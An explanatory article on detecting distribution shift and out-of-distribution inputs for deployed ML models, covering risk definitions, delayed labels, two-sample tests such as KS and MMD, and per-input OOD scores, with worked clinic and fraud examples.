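# Out-of-distribution detection in deployed models, and what its alarms say about risk

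## What a monitor of a deployed model watches, and why

Out-of-distribution detection checks whether the inputs that reach a machine learning model still resemble the data on which its developers built and tested it. A deployed model is one that people or software already rely on, such as a bank's model for spotting fraudulent card payments. Such a model returns a prediction for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and that prediction may look no different from the others. Operators therefore run a monitor alongside the model that compares incoming inputs with a stored set of earlier data, called the reference sample, and raises an alarm when the two differ too much.

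The operator's real worry is whether the model now makes more mistakes than it did in testing. Unfamiliar inputs and extra mistakes often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

### Risk on the source and on the target distribution

A model $f$ takes an input $X$, for instance the details of a payment, and returns a prediction $f(X)$. The correct answer is the label $Y$, here "fraud" or "genuine". A loss function $\ell(f(X), Y)$ puts a number on how bad the prediction was; the simplest one gives 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The model's risk is its expected loss,

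$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

which under that simplest loss is just the error rate.

A model's risk depends on where the inputs and labels come from. Developers train and evaluate the model on data from the source distribution, while the data in deployment come from the target distribution. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, write $R_S$ and $R_T$ for the risks on these two distributions. The operator wants to know the difference, $R_T - R_S$. Developers can estimate $R_S$ by counting the model's mistakes on labelled source data held back from training. For example, 400 errors in 10,000 cases give an estimate of 4%. If the deployed model errs on 7% of its cases, the difference is 3 percentage points, or 300 extra mistakes in every 10,000 predictions.

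A target distribution need not stand still, so Podkopaev and Ramdas also define a running risk, the average of the expected losses over the first $t$ deployed inputs:

$$R_T^{(t)} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X_i), Y_i)].$$

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also frames the monitoring problem in terms of source risk and running risk. The running risk reacts slowly because it is an average over the whole history. If the error rate is 4% for 9,000 inputs and then 14% for the next 1,000, the running risk rises only to 5%.

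### Labels that arrive late or never

If labels arrived promptly, the operator could count mistakes in deployment just as the developers did in testing. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (2020) gives internet ad serving and time-series prediction as examples of applications where labels arrive automatically and almost immediately. In ad serving, the label is whether the user clicks on the ad. In other applications, labels can take a long time to arrive.

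Card fraud comes to light relatively quickly. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured how long after the first fraud a card was blocked in a working fraud detection system. Only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day; most took up to a week or ten days. These figures exclude undetected fraud. When the cardholder has to report the fraud, the delay grows to nearly a month, according to *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020), and some disputed payments turn out not to be fraud. US cardholders have 60 days from the first statement that shows an error to dispute it, according to *What do I do if I dispute a charge*, an advice page from the OCC, a federal bank regulator. With monthly statements, a dispute can reach the bank some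 three months after the payment.

Part of the delay for loans comes from how default is defined. Under the Basel Framework, the banking rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a borrower defaults when they fall more than 90 days behind on a material debt, or earlier if the bank considers full repayment unlikely. Supervisors may extend the 90 days to as many as 180 for retail loans. Under the 90-day rule, even a borrower who never makes a payment isn't recorded as in default until three months after the first due date.

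Labels for churn, the loss of a subscriber, are delayed because the prediction covers a future period. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music-streaming model that predicts, seven days before each subscription expires, whether the customer will fail to renew within 30 days after expiry. A "failed to renew" label can't exist until 37 days after the prediction. If the model starts making errors on 1 March, the first customers it wrongly expected to stay will appear in the labels around 7 April.

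Scoring a deployed model on the labels that have arrived so far can give a biased estimate of its performance. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), the estimate is merely out of date if the timing and choice of labels depend neither on the model's decision nor on the label itself, but it is biased if they depend on either. Suppose that a model predicts which of 1,000 subscribers will leave, and that 100 of them will. Ten days after scoring, 700 of the other 900 have renewed, and those renewals are the only labels available. A useless model that predicts renewal for everybody is right on all 700, but its true error rate is 10%. In lending, some labels never arrive, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

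Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait for labels the blind period. During this time, operators rely on what they can see, mostly the model's inputs and outputs. Leest and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies of engineering practice, note that teams use such measures even though the measures correlate only weakly with actual losses in performance.

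### What NIST heard from practitioners

The problem extends beyond banks and subscription services. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was published in March 2026. It divides monitoring into six categories, one of which, functionality, concerns whether a system continues to work as intended. The barriers it lists in that category include the difficulty of detecting drift (change in the data over time) and degraded performance, and the lack of high-quality ground truth (correct labels for checking outputs). It also reports a gap in setting baselines and thresholds. Workshop attendees wanted agreement on which deviations from a baseline should trigger a review or a correction.

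Rao and colleagues drew their evidence from a literature review and three virtual workshops. The review began with 23 papers and grew to 87 as the team followed citations and took suggestions from attendees. The workshops, held in April and May 2025, included 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. That adds up to 216, although the team reports a total of over 250. The hosts took notes but nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations are near-verbatim. Two reviewers sorted the statements into themes.

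This is decent evidence that practitioners regard drift and missing labels as obstacles, but it doesn't show how often drift raises a model's error rate, because Rao and colleagues collected statements and did not measure deployed models. Even as evidence of practitioners' views, their support for the drift barrier is thin, consisting of a passage from one paper and a few attendees' questions, such as "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" The survey also focuses mainly on generative AI, though Rao and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning systems.

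### Covariate, label and concept shift

Drift can mean several kinds of change, which affect risk differently. Suppose a model at a walk-in clinic predicts whether a patient has flu, using only whether the patient has a fever. On the source distribution, 20% of patients have flu, 80% of flu patients have a fever, and 10% of the others do. Then 24% of all patients have a fever, and two thirds of those have flu. The model predicts flu only for patients with a fever. It misses the 4% of patients who have flu without fever and wrongly flags the 8% who have fever without flu, so its error rate is 12%.

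Now the clinic opens a phone line that persuades many callers without a fever to stay at home, whether or not they have flu. The share of patients with a fever doubles to 48%, but a fever is as strong a sign of flu as before. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes while the probability of each label given the input, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. The error rate climbs to about 19% because the model is still wrong about one in three patients with a fever and one in nineteen without, and more of the patients now have a fever.

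Suppose instead that a bad winter doubles the share of patients with flu to 40%, but flu patients still have a fever 80% of the time and other patients 10% of the time. This is label shift, in which the frequency of the labels, $P(Y)$, changes but the distribution of inputs given each label, $P(X \mid Y)$, doesn't.

Finally, concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. If another virus took the place of half the feverish flu cases, 24% of patients would still have a fever, but only a third of those would have flu.

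| | Patients with a fever | Chance of flu given fever | Chance of flu given no fever | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 24% | 67% | 5% | 12% |
| Covariate shift | 48% | 67% | 5% | 19% |
| Label shift | 38% | 84% | 13% | 14% |
| Concept shift | 24% | 33% | 5% | 20% |

The definitions overlap somewhat, because label shift usually changes $P(Y \mid X)$ too. In the bad winter, for example, the chance of flu given a fever rises from 67% to 84%. Label shift is distinct because $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same.

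A monitor without labels can use only the first column of the table. In the concept-shift row, that column matches the source exactly, but the error rate is the highest of the four. Solozobov tested the same situation on a public dataset of about 590,000 card transactions, injecting artificial shifts and simulating blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The monitor caught covariate shift in every window, both alone and mixed with other changes. It missed concept shift that left the input distribution unchanged, as any monitor that uses only the inputs must. Because the shifts were injected, the experiment can't show how often real fraudsters manage such a change.

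Real shifts seldom fit a single type. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that flu season changes how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms, so neither the covariate-shift nor the label-shift assumption holds. Some shifts come from errors in data processing. In the churn case of Leest and colleagues, recorded listening activity may fall because customers have lost interest, or because a faulty step in the data pipeline has filled in zeros for people who are listening as much as ever. The recorded inputs can look alike in both cases, although only the customers who have lost interest are more likely to leave.

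### Harmful and benign shift

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that for raising alarms, the distinction between covariate and label shift matters less than whether the shift does damage. They fix a tolerance $\varepsilon$ in advance and count a shift as harmful when

$$R_T > R_S + \varepsilon.$$

Any other shift is benign, including one that raises the risk by less than the tolerance. With a tolerance of 3 points, the clinic's limit is 15%. The phone line (19%) and the new virus (20%) are harmful, and the bad winter (14%) is benign, even though it moved the share of feverish patients from 24% to 38%. A large shift can also lower the risk. If the phone line had kept feverish callers at home and halved their share to 12%, the error rate would have dropped to about 9%.

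The operator has to set the tolerance before any alarm, because choosing it afterward can make almost any shift count as benign. The tolerance may also be relative, for example a quarter above the source risk, or be replaced by a fixed ceiling on the error rate. No statistical procedure can determine the number, because it depends on how harmful mistakes are. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), a position paper on medical AI, calls for clear reporting of margins and thresholds for this sort of monitoring.

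*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), an experimental study of shift detection, makes the same distinction between malignant and benign shifts. It notes that, without further assumptions, a shift can damage performance to any degree. In practice, distributions change constantly and the changes often do little harm, so an operator who treats every detected shift as an emergency will waste much effort.

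### Alarms about a population and about a single input

Monitors of inputs come in two types, and their alarms call for different responses. One type tests whether a whole batch of inputs comes from the same distribution as the reference sample. Rabanser and colleagues write its null hypothesis as $p(x) = q(x)$, where $p$ is the source distribution and $q$ is the target. The other type scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags those whose scores cross a threshold. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames this as a hypothesis test, on a sample of one, of whether $x$ came from the source distribution or a different one.

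Either alarm can occur at the clinic without the other. If the share of patients with a fever rises from 24% to 48%, the population has changed, even though no single patient is unusual. If the clinic also recorded temperatures, a reading of 60°C would be an obvious anomaly, probably a typing error, but one such reading among thousands would barely change the overall distribution. Rabanser and colleagues state that their batch tests can't determine whether any given input is in or out of distribution.

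An alarm about a single input lets the system use a fallback for that case, such as passing the patient to a nurse instead of acting on the prediction. An alarm about a population is a reason to investigate the cause of the change, pay for some fresh labels, or perhaps retrain the model, but it doesn't identify individual cases to hold back.

Neither alarm uses labels, however, and risk depends on them. The clinic's phone line would set off a population alarm whether it kept feverish or fever-free callers at home, but the error rate would rise by 7 points in one case and fall by 3 in the other. To work out what an alarm implies about risk, the operator needs some labels in addition to the inputs, or an assumption about how labels relate to inputs.

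## Two-sample tests: has the stream of inputs changed?

A monitor of the population compares the reference sample with a batch of recent inputs, called a window. Two random samples usually differ by chance even when they come from the same distribution, so the operator needs a rule for deciding whether a difference reflects a real change. A two-sample test provides that rule by testing the null hypothesis $p(x) = q(x)$, that the source and target distributions are the same.

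Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, divide the procedure into four steps. The operator first chooses a significance level $\alpha$, often 5%, and then computes a statistic that tends to be larger the more the samples differ. The third step is to compute the p-value, the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis were true. Finally, if the p-value is below $\alpha$, the test rejects the null hypothesis and the monitor raises an alarm.

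At the 5% level, a single test will wrongly flag up to 5% of unchanged batches, and these false alarms add up when the operator tests every day. A test can also miss a real change. Its power, the probability of detecting a change, depends on the kind of change and the number of inputs. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) points out that no test has guaranteed performance at a fixed sample size without assumptions about the distributions. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, especially when batches are small.

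### Kolmogorov–Smirnov: one variable at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the values of a single numerical variable, such as patients' temperatures at the clinic. Let $F(x)$ be the share of a sample's values that are at or below $x$. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' curves:

$$D = \sup_x |F_{\text{ref}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)|.$$

Suppose the clinic compares 100 past patients with 100 recent ones. Of the past patients, 70 had a temperature of 37.5°C or lower, compared with only 50 of the recent ones. If the curves are no further apart at any other temperature, $D = 0.20$. *A connective differentiation of textual production in interaction networks* (2014), which applies the test to text, gives the rule for rejecting the null hypothesis with samples of size $n$ and $m$:

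$$D > c(\alpha)\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}.$$

At the 5% level, $c(\alpha)$ is 1.36. With 100 patients in each sample, the threshold is $1.36 \times \sqrt{200/10{,}000} \approx 0.19$. The clinic's test statistic is just above this, so the monitor raises an alarm.

NIST's *Kolmogorov Smirnov Two Sample* notes that the test doesn't specify what the two samples' common distribution is. For continuous variables, the same threshold works whatever the shape of that distribution, so an operator can use it for temperatures, ages and payment amounts.

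### Maximum mean discrepancy: many variables together

Separate KS tests can miss a change in how variables relate to each other. Suppose fevers at the clinic become rarer among children and more common among pensioners, while the overall distributions of temperature and age stay the same. Neither a test on temperature nor a test on age would detect the change. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of drift monitoring, describes this as a drawback of testing each feature separately.

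Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the variables at once. It averages a function of the input over each distribution and subtracts one average from the other. If the distributions are the same, the difference is zero for every function. Gretton and colleagues define MMD as the largest difference across a chosen class of smooth functions.

Finding that function might seem to require an endless search, but for the class they recommend, the answer depends only on a kernel, a formula for how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

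$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{\gamma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\gamma$ sets how quickly it falls. With reference inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and new inputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$, Gretton and colleagues estimate the squared MMD as

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \bar{k}_{xx} + \bar{k}_{zz} - 2\,\bar{k}_{xz}.$$

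Here $\bar{k}_{xx}$ is the average similarity over all pairs of different reference inputs, and $\bar{k}_{zz}$ is the same average for the new inputs. The last term, $\bar{k}_{xz}$, is the average similarity over all pairs of one reference input and one new input.

For example, with a bandwidth of 1°C, two past patients have temperatures of 36.5°C and 37.0°C, and two recent ones have 38.5°C and 39.0°C. The similarity within each pair is 0.78, and the average similarity between a past and a recent patient is 0.04. The unbiased estimate of the squared MMD is therefore $0.78 + 0.78 - 2 \times 0.04 \approx 1.49$. If the past patients were at 36.5°C and 38.5°C and the recent ones at 37.0°C and 39.0°C, the estimate would be about −0.80. An unbiased estimate can be negative even though the true squared MMD can't. For a Gaussian kernel, the true value is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

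The operator can use a permutation test to decide whether an estimate is large enough for an alarm. The operator pools the two samples, splits them again at random and recomputes the statistic (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014, *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*). Repeating this many times shows what values to expect when there is no real difference between the groups. The 5% threshold is the value that only 5% of these results exceed.

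Computing exact MMD is slow for large samples because the number of pairs of inputs to compare grows with the square of the sample size. Two samples of 1,000 inputs contain about 2 million pairs. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) compared exact MMD with an approximation based on random features that needs less computing, and the two led to the same decisions in all three scenarios tested.

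### A classifier that separates old inputs from new ones

Another approach is to train a classifier to predict whether an input came from the reference sample or the recent batch. This domain classifier is separate from the deployed model and needs no hand-labeled data, since the operator knows which sample each input came from.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab take two samples of equal size, label each input as old or new, shuffle them together and set some aside. They train a classifier on the rest and measure its accuracy on the inputs set aside. If the two distributions are the same, no classifier can do better than guessing, and the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with a success rate of one half. With 1,000 inputs set aside, an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level.

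They also derive an approximate formula for the test's power. If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$ and there are $n_{\text{te}}$ inputs set aside, the power is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n_{\text{te}}} - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/2}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4} - \epsilon^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A classifier that is right 53% of the time has about a 21% chance of revealing the change with 200 inputs, 60% with 1,000, and almost 100% with 10,000. Setting aside more inputs makes the accuracy estimate more precise, but it leaves fewer for training, so the classifier may not learn the difference in the first place.

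The classifier's accuracy is easy to interpret. An accuracy of 53% means that the classifier can barely distinguish old inputs from new ones, whatever the p-value. The operator can also see where the samples differ by examining the inputs that the classifier most confidently marks as new.

### Reducing images to a few numbers

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 variables. MMD can handle that many in principle, but Reddi and colleagues found that its power falls as the number of variables grows. They compared two normal distributions whose means differed by 1 in a single variable, then added variables that had the same distribution in both. Power fell for every bandwidth they tried. The added variables contribute random variation to the distance between any two inputs, which makes the real difference harder to detect.

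Earlier experiments suggested that MMD works well with many variables. Reddi and colleagues attribute part of that impression to simulations in which every added variable also shifted, so the total difference grew with the number of variables. In their own comparison, they added variables while holding constant the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are.

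Operators therefore often reduce each input to a few numbers before testing. Principal components analysis, for example, keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Operators can also use the deployed model itself. A classifier with ten classes turns each image into ten probabilities, and the operator can test whether their distribution has changed.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) explains why this works under label shift. At the clinic, the model predicts flu for 80% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. If a share $s$ of patients have flu, the model predicts flu for a share $0.1 + 0.7s$, so any change in $s$ changes the share of flu predictions. The bad winter raised that share from 24% to 38%. With more classes, this requires the model's confusion matrix, which records how often it predicts each class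 for each true class, to be invertible. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the method had more power than a direct test on the images and came close to a test that used the true labels.

The reduction can also hide a change. If the clinic's model ignores age, an influx of older patients with the usual temperatures leaves its outputs unchanged. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are easy to construct for any reduction, but suspect they are rare when nobody is trying to deceive the monitor.

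Testing ten probabilities separately gives the monitor ten chances of a false alarm. If the tests were independent and each used the 5% level, at least one would raise a false alarm on 40% of unchanged batches. With the Bonferroni correction, the monitor divides the significance level $\alpha$ by the number of tests, $K$, and rejects the null hypothesis only if the smallest p-value is below $\alpha/K$. With ten tests, each one uses a level of 0.5%. For samples of 100 inputs, this raises the KS threshold from 0.19 to 0.24, so the monitor has somewhat less power to detect a real change.

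### The experiments in *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser and colleagues compared these approaches on two ten-class image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). In some tests they added noise to the test images at three strengths, or rotated, shifted and enlarged them. In others they removed images of one class or added adversarial perturbations, which are small changes designed to fool a classifier. The alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images.

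For each shift, they ran the tests at the 5% level on samples of 10 to 10,000 target images and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. They used at most 1,000 images for MMD because it takes a lot of computation. The best method overall applied KS tests with the Bonferroni correction to the model's output probabilities. MMD worked best with an untrained autoencoder, a neural network with random weights that compresses each image to 32 numbers.

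| Share of shifts detected | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on the model's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on the untrained autoencoder's output | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| KS on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The output probabilities worked well even for shifts that broke the label-shift assumption, and an operator with a working classifier already has them. The domain classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer, probably because it had too little data to learn from. Lopez-Paz and Oquab did better with a small neural network, which distinguished conference papers in different subject areas in every trial with 138 to 394 papers set aside for testing. A domain classifier evidently needs less data when the two groups are easier to separate.

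Large shifts were much easier to detect than small ones. Tests on the output probabilities detected 54% of large shifts with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect the same share of small ones. The averages in the table therefore depend on the mix of shifts that Rabanser and colleagues chose, so an operator can't treat them as the chance of detecting the next real change.

### What comparisons from 2025 and 2026 add

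KS tests also did well on tabular data. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated daily monitoring of Adult Income, a standard dataset with 14 features, and gradually raised people's ages over ten days. With 200 people in each daily batch and a final increase of 20 years, KS raised an alarm on 90% of the days with drift, a domain classifier on 46%, and MMD with its default settings on none.

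Despite that result, MMD can be useful in other settings. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* shifted all ten features of a dataset at once, and both KS and MMD detected the shift in all 50 trials. One would expect this contrast from the work of Reddi and colleagues, because in Singh's experiment only age changed, and the other 13 features diluted the difference that MMD measured.

Singh's false alarm figures are less trustworthy. The counts with and without the Bonferroni correction are identical at every batch size, although Singh concludes that the correction sharply reduces false alarms. Singh also gives the corrected level as 0.007, but 0.05 divided by 14 is about 0.0036. Without a correction, 14 independent tests at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about half of all days, but the "uncorrected" KS monitor raised one on fewer than one day in 30 on average. Perhaps the software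 had already applied a correction.

Detection depends on batch size as well as the choice of test. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) divided 5,000 inputs into batches of different sizes to avoid the computation needed to run MMD on all of them together. When the means or correlations of the features had changed, MMD missed fewer shifts with a few large batches than with many small ones.

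Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, studied window size for aerial photographs of the kind a drone might take. They trained three image classifiers on the RESISC45 collection and used two other collections, AID and UC Merced, as the shifted data. The accuracy of one classifier, ResNet-18, fell from 98.2% on RESISC45 to 84.4% on UC Merced.

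Almansour and Tonguz then applied tests from two open-source libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, to windows of 16, 32 and 64 images, using the numbers that the classifier computes just before its final layer. Detection generally improved with larger windows, but the tests differed widely. With ResNet-18 on UC Merced, the Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of KS, detected the shift consistently even with 16 images. A test based on Hellinger distance had a low detection rate with small windows. The ranking of the tests varied with the model and dataset, so a test that works for one drone may not suit another. They measured the detection rate only on shifted windows, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

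Larger windows take longer to fill. At one image per second, a window of 64 takes about a minute, and Almansour and Tonguz left this wait out of their timings. Operators can avoid waiting for a new window to fill by using a sliding one, which drops the oldest input whenever a new one arrives. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a sliding window of classifier scores for its KS test and keeps the reference sample fixed so that it can't drift along with the new data.

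Even with a sliding window, older inputs can mask a sudden change. Suppose a shift produces a KS gap of 0.4 once it fills the window, and the reference sample is very large. The threshold for a window of $n$ inputs is then roughly $1.36/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.34 for 16 inputs and 0.17 for 64. Sixteen inputs after the shift begins, the small window contains only shifted data, and its gap of 0.4 raises an alarm. The large window is still three quarters old data, so its gap is only 0.1, and it needs about 12 more inputs to reach its threshold. However, a lasting shift with a gap of 0.25 would probably trigger an alarm only in the large window. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for monitors that watch a model's errors.

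### Sample size and statistical significance

The KS threshold falls as samples grow. At the 5% level, with equal numbers of reference and new inputs, it is:

| Inputs on each side | KS threshold |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 |

A clinic with 100 patients in each sample can miss a change that moves 15% of patients' temperatures from below 37.5°C to above it. An online service with 100,000 inputs in each sample will flag a change that moves only 1% of them. Real populations are rarely identical from one month to the next, so with enough data, a test of exact equality will almost always find a difference.

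The simulations in *A Statistical Distance Derived From The Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* (2017) include two fixed normal distributions whose KS gap settles at 0.044 as the samples grow. Shifting a normally distributed variable by about a ninth of its standard deviation would produce a gap of this size. The difference between the distributions stays the same, but the test's threshold falls as the samples grow. A gap of 0.044 is far below the threshold with 100 inputs on each side, exceeds it from around 1,900, and is seven times the threshold with 100,000.

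The p-value changes even more with sample size. An observed gap of 0.01 has a p-value of about 0.7 with 10,000 inputs on each side and about 0.0001 with 100,000. *A Shortcut to Statistically Steady-State Turbulence with Flow Matching* (2026), a study of simulated fluid flow, reports $D$ instead of p-values because the p-values became too small for the computer to represent at about 10,000 samples.

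Operators can also report $D$, or the accuracy of a domain classifier, and set a minimum for it in advance. An online service might ignore any gap below 0.05, however small the p-value. But when data are scarce, chance alone can push the gap above a fixed minimum. Singh's experiment included the population stability index, a measure popular in industry that sorts a variable into bins and compares the share of inputs in each. Its usual alarm threshold is 0.2, whatever the sample size. With no drift at all, it raised an alarm on all 30 days when batches contained 50 people, but on fewer than two days on average when they contained 200. Requiring both a small p-value and a sufficiently large gap protects against alarms over trivial differences in large samples and chance differences in small ones.

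A p-value measures the evidence that the inputs have changed, not the harm the change does, and it depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the change. When Rabanser and colleagues compared MNIST's standard training and test sets, they found an unintended shift. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right, and a KS test gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$, far below the corrected threshold of $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$. Their check with labelled examples nevertheless classed the shift as harmless. In the study of aerial photographs, by contrast, ResNet-18 lost 14 percentage points of accuracy on a shift that the Hellinger test often missed in windows of 16 images.

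## OOD scores: is this input unfamiliar?

A detector that checks inputs individually rather than in batches gives each one an OOD score, which should be higher the less the input resembles the source data.

An input can be unfamiliar because its class is new or because a known class appears in a new form. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, trucks and airplanes. A photograph of a dog belongs to a new class, so all three possible answers are wrong. A pencil drawing of a cat has a new form, but "cat" is still the right answer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call the first case a semantic shift and the second a covariate shift. They point out that people often want a model to handle drawings, noisy images or scans from a new hospital, not just flag them.

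Research on OOD scores mostly concerns unseen classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, describes the task as identifying images that belong to none of the classifier's categories. The benchmark also has a "full-spectrum" setting that covers both detection and the ability to handle altered images of known classes. Researchers call an unseen class near OOD if it resembles the known ones, as dogs resemble cats, and far OOD if it doesn't.

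### Five ways to score an input

A neural network classifier first turns an image into a list of numbers called features. It then combines the features into one number per class, the logit $f_k(x)$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

The simplest OOD score uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the class that the model predicts:

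$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x).$$

An unfamiliar image should leave the model unsure which class to choose, so this score is one minus the top class probability. Logits of 6, 2 and 1 give a top probability of 0.98 and a score of 0.02. Logits of 2, 1 and 1 give a top probability of 0.58 and a score of 0.42. The score fails when the model is confident about a kind of image absent from its training data. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks and then tested it on images of dogs. It classified the dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

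Softmax discards the overall size of the logits. Logits of 6, 2 and 1 give exactly the same probabilities as 3, −1 and −2, although the image produced a weaker response in the second case. The energy score keeps this information:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}.$$

The energies here are about −6 and −3, so the image with the weaker response counts as less familiar. But an OOD image can produce large logits too. Li and colleagues took classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested them on close-up photographs of striped textures. Energy, MSP and the other logit-based scores did about as well as chance at detecting that these images were OOD.

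The Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead. Developers average the features of the training images in each class to get a mean $\mu_c$, and estimate a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features usually vary around those means. The score is the distance from the new image's features, $\phi(x)$, to the nearest class mean:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c).$$

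The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to departures in directions where features normally vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a departure of 2 units adds 1 to the score in the first feature and 16 in the second.

This formula assumes that each class's features follow a normal distribution with the same covariance. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that several strong image models violate this assumption badly. In those models, images with small feature values got low scores whether or not they were OOD. A plain black image often produces small features, so it can be scored as familiar. Müller and Hein fixed this by scaling every feature vector to length 1 before computing the distance, which improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet models.

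Nearest-neighbour scoring makes no assumption about the shape of each class. The detector stores the features of the training images, usually scaled to length 1, and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest:

$$s_{\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert \hat\phi(x) - \hat\phi_{(k)} \rVert.$$

Using the $k$-th neighbour instead of the closest prevents a single odd training image from making a strange input look familiar. The score fails when the features of a new class fall among the stored ones. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 narrow classes, and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The features of CIFAR-10's broad categories fall within the range that the narrow classes cover. Neither nearest-neighbour nor Mahalanobis scoring got above 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

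A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves and needs no classes. If it assigns a probability density $\hat p(x)$ to an input, the natural score is

$$s_{\text{gen}}(x) = -\log \hat p(x),$$

which is high for inputs that the model considers improbable. However, an individual input can be improbable without being foreign. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the images are dogs, each dog breed accounts for 0.05% of the data and each cat breed for 5%. A model that captured these frequencies perfectly would rate every dog as 100 times less likely than a cat, although both are in-distribution.

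Even with an exact model, density can be a poor score. In another of their examples, the source data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the OOD data one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The true source density makes an input of −2 as suspicious as one of 2, although the OOD data are almost all positive. A wrong model centred far below zero would treat larger values as more suspicious and detect the OOD data better. It would rank a random OOD input as more suspicious than a random source input about 92% of the time, compared with about 86% for the true density.

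Generative detectors can still work well in some fields. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that MSP was poor at separating OOD from ordinary recordings of brain activity, and that a generative detector did much better.

### Choosing a threshold and measuring a detector

The usual way to set a threshold requires only source data. The developer scores 10,000 source inputs held back from training, sorts the scores and picks the value that 9,500 of them don't exceed. The detector's false positive rate will then be about 5% on further inputs from the source distribution. The developer can't use these data to work out what share of OOD inputs the detector will catch. The false positive rate also may not stay at 5% if the source inputs change form, because blurrier photographs of known classes may get higher scores.

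Researchers compare detectors on collections of OOD inputs, often by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses at random. AUROC includes performance at thresholds that no operator would use, so papers also report performance at a single threshold.

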